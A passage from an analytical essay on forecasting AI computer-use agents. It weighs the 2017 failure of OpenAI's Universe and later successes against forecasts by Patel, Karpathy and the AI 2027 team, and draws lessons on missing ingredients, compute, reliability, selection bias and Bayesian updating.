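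The first reason turned out to be a matter of cost, since developers now run thousands of virtual machines at once. Patel said the second, a shortage of data, could possibly be solved by having models program millions of toy interfaces to practise on, but he doubted this would happen soon. CUA-Gym did it on a smaller scale within about a year, but its gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar websites, so the shortage has eased but not ended. The third reason is hard to test because the leading companies don't publish which ideas they needed or how long they took.

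Patel's bet against the forecast therefore looks better than the reasons he gave for it. Agents on OSWorld 2.0 often failed because they lost track of the job. This failure is closer to another argument in the same essay, that models don't build up context and learn from their mistakes as an employee does.

His own date is later, but it is for a larger task, which is to do everything a competent manager could do about a small business's taxes in a week. He compared computer use in 2025 to language models at the time of GPT-2, and pointed out that GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2. The trend in horizons is consistent with his date. If the horizon is between 39 and 74 minutes in November 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach a 40-hour week between July and November 2028. But an agent with that horizon would succeed at week-long tasks only half the time, and few businesses would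 accept that success rate for their taxes.

Karpathy's forecast is harder to score because the result depends heavily on what counts as an agent. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he read the interview, and he noticed that Karpathy was using a stricter definition. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a decade "seems like an eternity" unless such an agent must be close to general human-level intelligence. He expected many of the problems with computer use to be solved quickly.

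Patel pressed Karpathy on why it would take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail, and said that when he averaged it out, "it just feels like a decade". That experience is worth something, but other people can't use it to update the forecast. One of the gaps he listed, that agents "can't do computer use", has narrowed a great deal in a year. The other gaps, such as learning on the job, may still justify his date.

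AI Digest's survey is the cleanest way to compare the two kinds of forecast, because the same people made both. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the forecasters' 80% ranges contained the outcome, compared with only 58% for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

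Benchmark forecasts were more accurate than forecasts of practical effects, but the latter were not always too optimistic. The AI Futures Project noted that computer-using assistants struggled to find users, yet the survey underestimated AI revenue for the same year. That revenue came from every kind of AI product, so a forecaster could be too optimistic about computer-control agents and still underestimate it. The coding agent Claude Code, for example, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, according to the project.

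Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and useful work is growing. He compared horizons derived from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their internal research. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, he derived a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts the internal horizon at about 12 minutes.

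Part of this gap comes from the method. Naam's 26.7 hours at 80% success is almost what METR measured in November at 50%. With METR's average value of $\beta$, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to five to six hours at 80%. This lowers the ratio from 133 to about 27, which is still very large. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. His comparison concerns AI research, which is mostly coding, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that operate a screen.

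METR's own November results support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Experts have to judge whether a design succeeds, and a program can't easily turn that judgement into a reward.

### Revisions in 2026

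Several of these forecasters changed their minds during 2026, mostly because of progress outside computer use. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He was impressed by how quickly AI had gone from school competitions to famous open problems in mathematics. He argued that AI research rewards the same persistence on well-defined problems, so AI could soon speed up its own development.

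Patel's argument gives a new route to the tax-filing agent, in which automated researchers solve the remaining problems, but he still holds his old objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published 11 days later, he repeats that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

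During 2025, the AI 2027 team came to expect slower progress. Early in 2026, they calculated that if progress continued at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, its rapid takeoff would be delayed to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to 2027 as the likely year for an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. That estimate put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible.

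Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, now expects superintelligence in 2027. His opponent in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, which is similar to what OpenAI's Universe team was aiming for.

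## What one failure and return can teach a forecaster

Forecasters who know that computer control failed in 2017 and worked in 2025 still give dates for capable AI agents that differ by a decade or more, partly because they draw different lessons from that history. Four lessons are common, and the record supports each only in part.

### Blaming the method and not the task

The most popular lesson is that a failed attempt is evidence against the method of its day, not against the task. An attempt tests the task together with a particular method and a limited amount of data and computing power. Methods improve over time, and data and computing power grow, while the task stays the same. If people can already do the task, it is clearly possible, so a failure should only lower a forecaster's opinion of the method.

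The robotics researcher Alex Irpan took roughly this view of deep reinforcement learning in February 2018, two months before OpenAI replaced Universe. Irpan (2018) had looked for commercial uses and could name only two projects, both at Google. But he saw no reason it couldn't work given more time. If somebody asked whether it could solve their problem, he planned to say no and tell them to ask again in a few years.

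This lesson can excuse any number of failures unless forecasters at least revise their expected date after each one. People drive every day, for example, so self-driving cars were always possible, but a forecaster who learned only that from each setback would have predicted success too early for decades. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986. He had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the problem was nearly solved. In October 2025, he still considered it far from finished.

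Reinforcement learning from random weights failed at computer control in 2017, but developers now use reinforcement learning to improve agents that start from pretrained models. A forecaster who gave up on the whole technique in 2018 would have missed part of what made the later agents work.

### Naming the missing ingredient

A forecaster would make a more useful forecast by naming the missing ingredient and estimating when it will arrive. This works if the forecaster can identify the ingredient and if its arrival is easier to predict than success at the task. In 2016, few people would have identified pretraining on text as the missing ingredient.

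That June, OpenAI listed an agent that understands language and an agent that solves many games as separate goals, though it expected progress on one project to help the others. It wrote that its current ideas would not be enough and that games would require advances in generative models and reinforcement learning. That December, Sutskever still hoped that varied tasks would produce general algorithms that researchers could then apply to language. Instead, language models came first, and developers applied them to computer control.

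By 2018, some critics could describe what agents lacked but not what would supply it. Irpan listed nine ways deep reinforcement learning might come to work, including using it only as a final step, after another method had produced a reasonable policy, and starting from good priors. Together, these two are close to how developers train agents today. But Irpan hoped to get the prior from metalearning, in which an agent practises many tasks to learn new ones faster, and did not list pretraining on text. The Gradient's *How to fix reinforcement learning* also argued that people learn games quickly because of their earlier experience, and it too proposed metalearning and transfer between tasks.

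In June 2019, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues suggested in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that pretraining on general text might give reinforcement-learning agents a better start. An agent that has read that keys open doors and boxes does not have to discover this by trying every object on every lock. Earlier attempts had mostly used small collections of text or artificial language, but Luketina and colleagues thought recent language models justified a much more ambitious attempt. They also correctly warned that connecting words to what an agent observes remained a serious problem.

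They wrote this four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, when the ingredient they named had already begun to appear. Even so, a forecaster who took them seriously would have had more than five years' notice of Claude's computer use.

Language models would have been easy to ignore, because many experts still saw little practical value in them. Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, admits regarding them as "fun toys" from about 2018 to 2021, despite studying them professionally. Two years after Irpan's post, Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, credited better algorithms with tackling most of the problems Irpan had raised. A forecaster who asked specialists in 2020 could have been told that better algorithms, rather than language models, had already supplied what was missing.

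Naming ingredients is still useful if the forecaster leaves substantial probability for one that nobody has thought of. Irpan's list was fairly good, since fine-tuning, learned rewards and better hardware all played a part in later agents. It was least helpful about where the prior would come from, which a forecaster needed to know to estimate a date.

### Whether the delay was one of knowledge or compute

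Schulman has said that a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 by 2018 or 2019, which suggests that the delay was partly due to a lack of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate computing power because it grows fairly steadily, but they can't extrapolate the arrival of new ideas in the same way.

Schulman's own example, nanoGPT, is far too small to settle the question, but a larger one is easy to work out. Suppose a company in 2018 had used 1,000 graphics cards for six months, each performing 3 trillion useful operations per second. That comes to about $4.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token,

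$$6 \times (3 \times 10^9) \times (2.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.7 \times 10^{22}$$

so the company could have trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. This is about a seventh of the computation that went into GPT-3, and OpenAI or Google could have afforded it. With today's data and training methods, such a model would probably beat the original GPT-3, though it might fall short of GPT-3.5. Schulman's claim is therefore optimistic but not absurd.

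Others put more weight on compute. Reviewing his own forecasts, Irpan (2024) quotes his 2020 judgement that progress in learning from unlabelled data felt "compute driven" and owed little to new algorithms. The essayist Gwern describes older papers that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the data and compute to make it work. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) similarly argues that most of the five years between the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and ChatGPT went into scaling up.

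These accounts are compatible. With hindsight, a company in 2018 would have known which training run was worth paying for. Without it, developers had to increase the size of their models step by step and see what each larger model could do. Compute set the earliest possible date for working agents, and developers took several years longer because they didn't know what compute could do. A forecaster with a good chart of computing costs could have estimated the earliest date, but not the extra delay.

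Schulman's counterfactual also covers only part of what computer control needed, because a text model at the level of GPT-3.5 could not have read a desktop screenshot.

### How fast progress is once the ingredient arrives

Some forecasters expect fast progress once the missing ingredient appears, because the environments, benchmarks and goals already exist. MiniWoB fits this expectation well. Its tasks had been available since 2017, and agents with pretrained language models went from completing about half of them to scoring at human level within about a year.

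Real software fits it less well, because developers had to build most of the environments again. XLANG Lab created OSWorld in 2024, long after OpenAI dropped Universe. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He takes this as a sign that the models are still far from learning as people do, since a human-like learner wouldn't need a special practice environment for each skill. The goal, the interface and some small web pages survived from 2016, but most of the infrastructure did not.

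Astral Codex Ten gives a better reason to expect fast progress. Unlike in 2017, companies have already built very large computing clusters, so the next important idea will not have to wait for them.

Self-driving cars show that the final gains in reliability can be slow even when an early demonstration looks nearly perfect. Karpathy calls this a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Computer control has the same problem on long jobs. To finish a job of 36 subgoals, four times as many as in a typical OSWorld-Pro task, an agent that cannot recover from a failed subgoal must succeed at every one.

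| Reliability per subgoal | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 99% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 96% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% |

The step from 90% to 99% raises the benchmark score by 67 percentage points, but the last step raises it by only 3. If each step takes the same amount of work, scores will rise sharply and then appear to level off while the agent still fails one job in 28. That failure rate may be acceptable for sorting receipts but not for paying suppliers.

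Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because developers had to solve perception and common sense, which pretrained models now supply. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because the models still make many mistakes, but he agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical, so computer-control agents will probably spread faster than self-driving cars did. The gap between a good demonstration and a dependable product is still a reason to forecast the two separately.

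### Whether agents will stall again

Karpathy thinks today's agents may lack other things they need. People most often point to continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience on the job. On this view, today's agents will stall until they have it, just as the early agents got nowhere until they had a prior.

Patel (2025) reached this view after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. He rated their work on tidying transcripts and choosing clips five out of ten, and complained mainly that they didn't improve with practice as a person would. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever agreed about the problem, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also said that networks' tendency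 to forget old skills as they learn new ones is "totally curable", though he has an interest in saying this because he has founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

Two benchmarks from 2026 support the claim that agents learn poorly from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents improve over a series of related tasks, separately from how good they were at the start. Agents often inferred too much from the latest example or failed to reuse what they had learned. Dedicated memory systems did worse than leaving the earlier experience in the model's prompt. *AhaBench* (2026) keeps a later test fixed and varies the experience that comes before it. Experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, whose score rose by 12.57 points, but every model lost much of its gain when the researchers withdrew hints.

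A weakness does not necessarily prevent progress, however. World of Bits agents scored close to zero on the tasks most like office work, whereas agents without continual learning already complete a substantial share of OSWorld 2.0's long workflows. The best completion rate on those workflows rose by at least half between June and December 2026. Experts may also be wrong about which ingredient is missing, as they were in 2018. Ingredients can partly replace one another too, so longer prompts and better notes might provide some of the benefits of continual learning. Results from Asawa and colleagues suggest that this substitute is still poor, but it is the one that worked best.

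Forecasters also disagree about how long a stall would last. Astral Codex Ten predicts that after a few months of confusion, companies would find a replacement among the ideas they already have. Computer control is a counterexample, because researchers in 2018 had plenty of alternatives to try and still took six years to find a replacement. Companies now have far more money, staff and AI assistance, so the next delay could well be shorter. The clearest sign of a stall would be a year of flat completion rates on long workflows despite much more compute, and that hasn't happened.

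### Ideas that did not come back

All four lessons come from an idea that returned. People write about such ideas because they returned, and give little attention to failed ideas that never do. This selection bias can be large. Suppose 20 of 100 failed ideas succeed within a decade, and a forecaster remembers nine in ten of those but only one in ten of the rest. The forecaster then remembers 18 successes and 8 failures, and concludes that 69% of failed ideas come back, when only 20% do.

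| Idea | Early work | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | AlexNet, an image-recognition network, won over the field in 2012 |
| Self-driving cars | 1986 | Near-perfect demonstration in about 2014; still limited in 2025 |
| Computer control | 2016 | Useful agents from 2024 |
| Expert systems | 1970s | Commercial boom in the 1980s; companies lost interest by the early 1990s |
| Neural architecture search | 2017 | Larger standard networks made much of it unnecessary |

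Expert systems were programs built from rules that engineers wrote after questioning specialists. Software that gives specialist advice did return, but through language models rather than hand-written rules.

Neural architecture search, which uses a learning algorithm to design neural networks, shows why an idea shouldn't be judged by its early results. Irpan singled it out for praise in 2018. It had a clear reward, the accuracy of the finished network, and produced a leading design after 12,800 trials. Gwern, who had also been enthusiastic, later concluded that the compute would have been better used to make a standard model larger.

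A research field can die out because its task has been solved. Gwern gives the example of text style transfer, which rewrites a passage in a different style. Research on it died out because general language models could do it. This supports separating the method from the task, but it also means a forecaster has to decide what counts as the same idea before counting how many ideas come back.

Forecasters can reduce selection bias by checking a list of goals written before the results were known. OpenAI's 2016 goals included a robot that does basic housework, an agent that follows complex instructions in ordinary language, and a single agent that plays many games. Ten years later, the language agent exists. If Erdil's forecast for 2027 is correct, the games goal would be met too, and Patel reports that Erdil also expects robots to fold laundry at about human speed by then. One clear success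 out of three in a decade, with the other two perhaps close, is a weaker record than computer control alone suggests, though three goals from one ambitious organisation are a tiny sample.

Astral Codex Ten suggests a rough rule for waiting times, often called Lindy's law: if something has already taken $t$ years, the chance that it will take at least $x$ more is

$$P(\text{wait} \geq x) = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

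The median remaining wait is therefore $t$ years, with a 25% chance that it is at most $t/3$ years. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years.

The rule's estimate for computer control in 2018 depends heavily on the starting date. If we count from Universe, two years had passed, and the chance of waiting at least six more was 25%. If we count from Branavan and colleagues' Windows program of 2009, nine years had passed, and the chance was 60%. The rule is a reasonable check on overconfidence but can't replace knowledge of the case.

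### A forecast from 2018

A worked example shows how much Universe's failure should have mattered. Suppose a forecaster in April 2018 wants to know whether, by the end of 2025, an agent will complete at least a third of a varied set of desktop tasks through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The two hypotheses are that the task is "near", needing one or two ingredients that could arrive within a decade, or "far", needing something close to full human intelligence. The numbers below are illustrative.

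| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the failure | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that Universe fails by 2018 | 80% | 99% |
| Chance of success by the end of 2025, after that failure | 50% | 5% |

Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the task is near:

$$P(\text{near} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.99} \approx 0.55$$

The forecast for 2025 is then $0.55 \times 0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.05$, or about 30%. Before the failure it was 38%, which included the chance that Universe would succeed. Most of the drop comes from losing that chance, and only about two points come from judging the task to be harder.

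The update is small because failure was likely under both hypotheses. A forecaster who gave Universe only a 30% chance of failing if the task was near would have ended up at 19%. But OpenAI wrote at launch that solving Universe would take an agent far beyond current techniques, so 80% is more reasonable than 30%.

Evidence from another field could have mattered more. By the end of 2018, pretrained language models were transferring what they had learned to many language tasks. If the forecaster had thought this was twice as likely when computer control was near as when it was not, the probability of "near" would have risen to 71% and the forecast to 37%, almost cancelling the effect of the failure. A forecaster who dismissed language models as unimportant would have stayed at 30%.

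When OpenAI's CUA passed the one-third mark on OSWorld in January 2025, that success was much stronger evidence about the task than the earlier failure had been. On these numbers, success was ten times as likely if the task was near as if it was far, while failure was only 1.24 times as likely if the task was far. But the success is weak evidence about who forecast well, because a forecast of 60% gave it only twice the probability that a forecast of 30% did.
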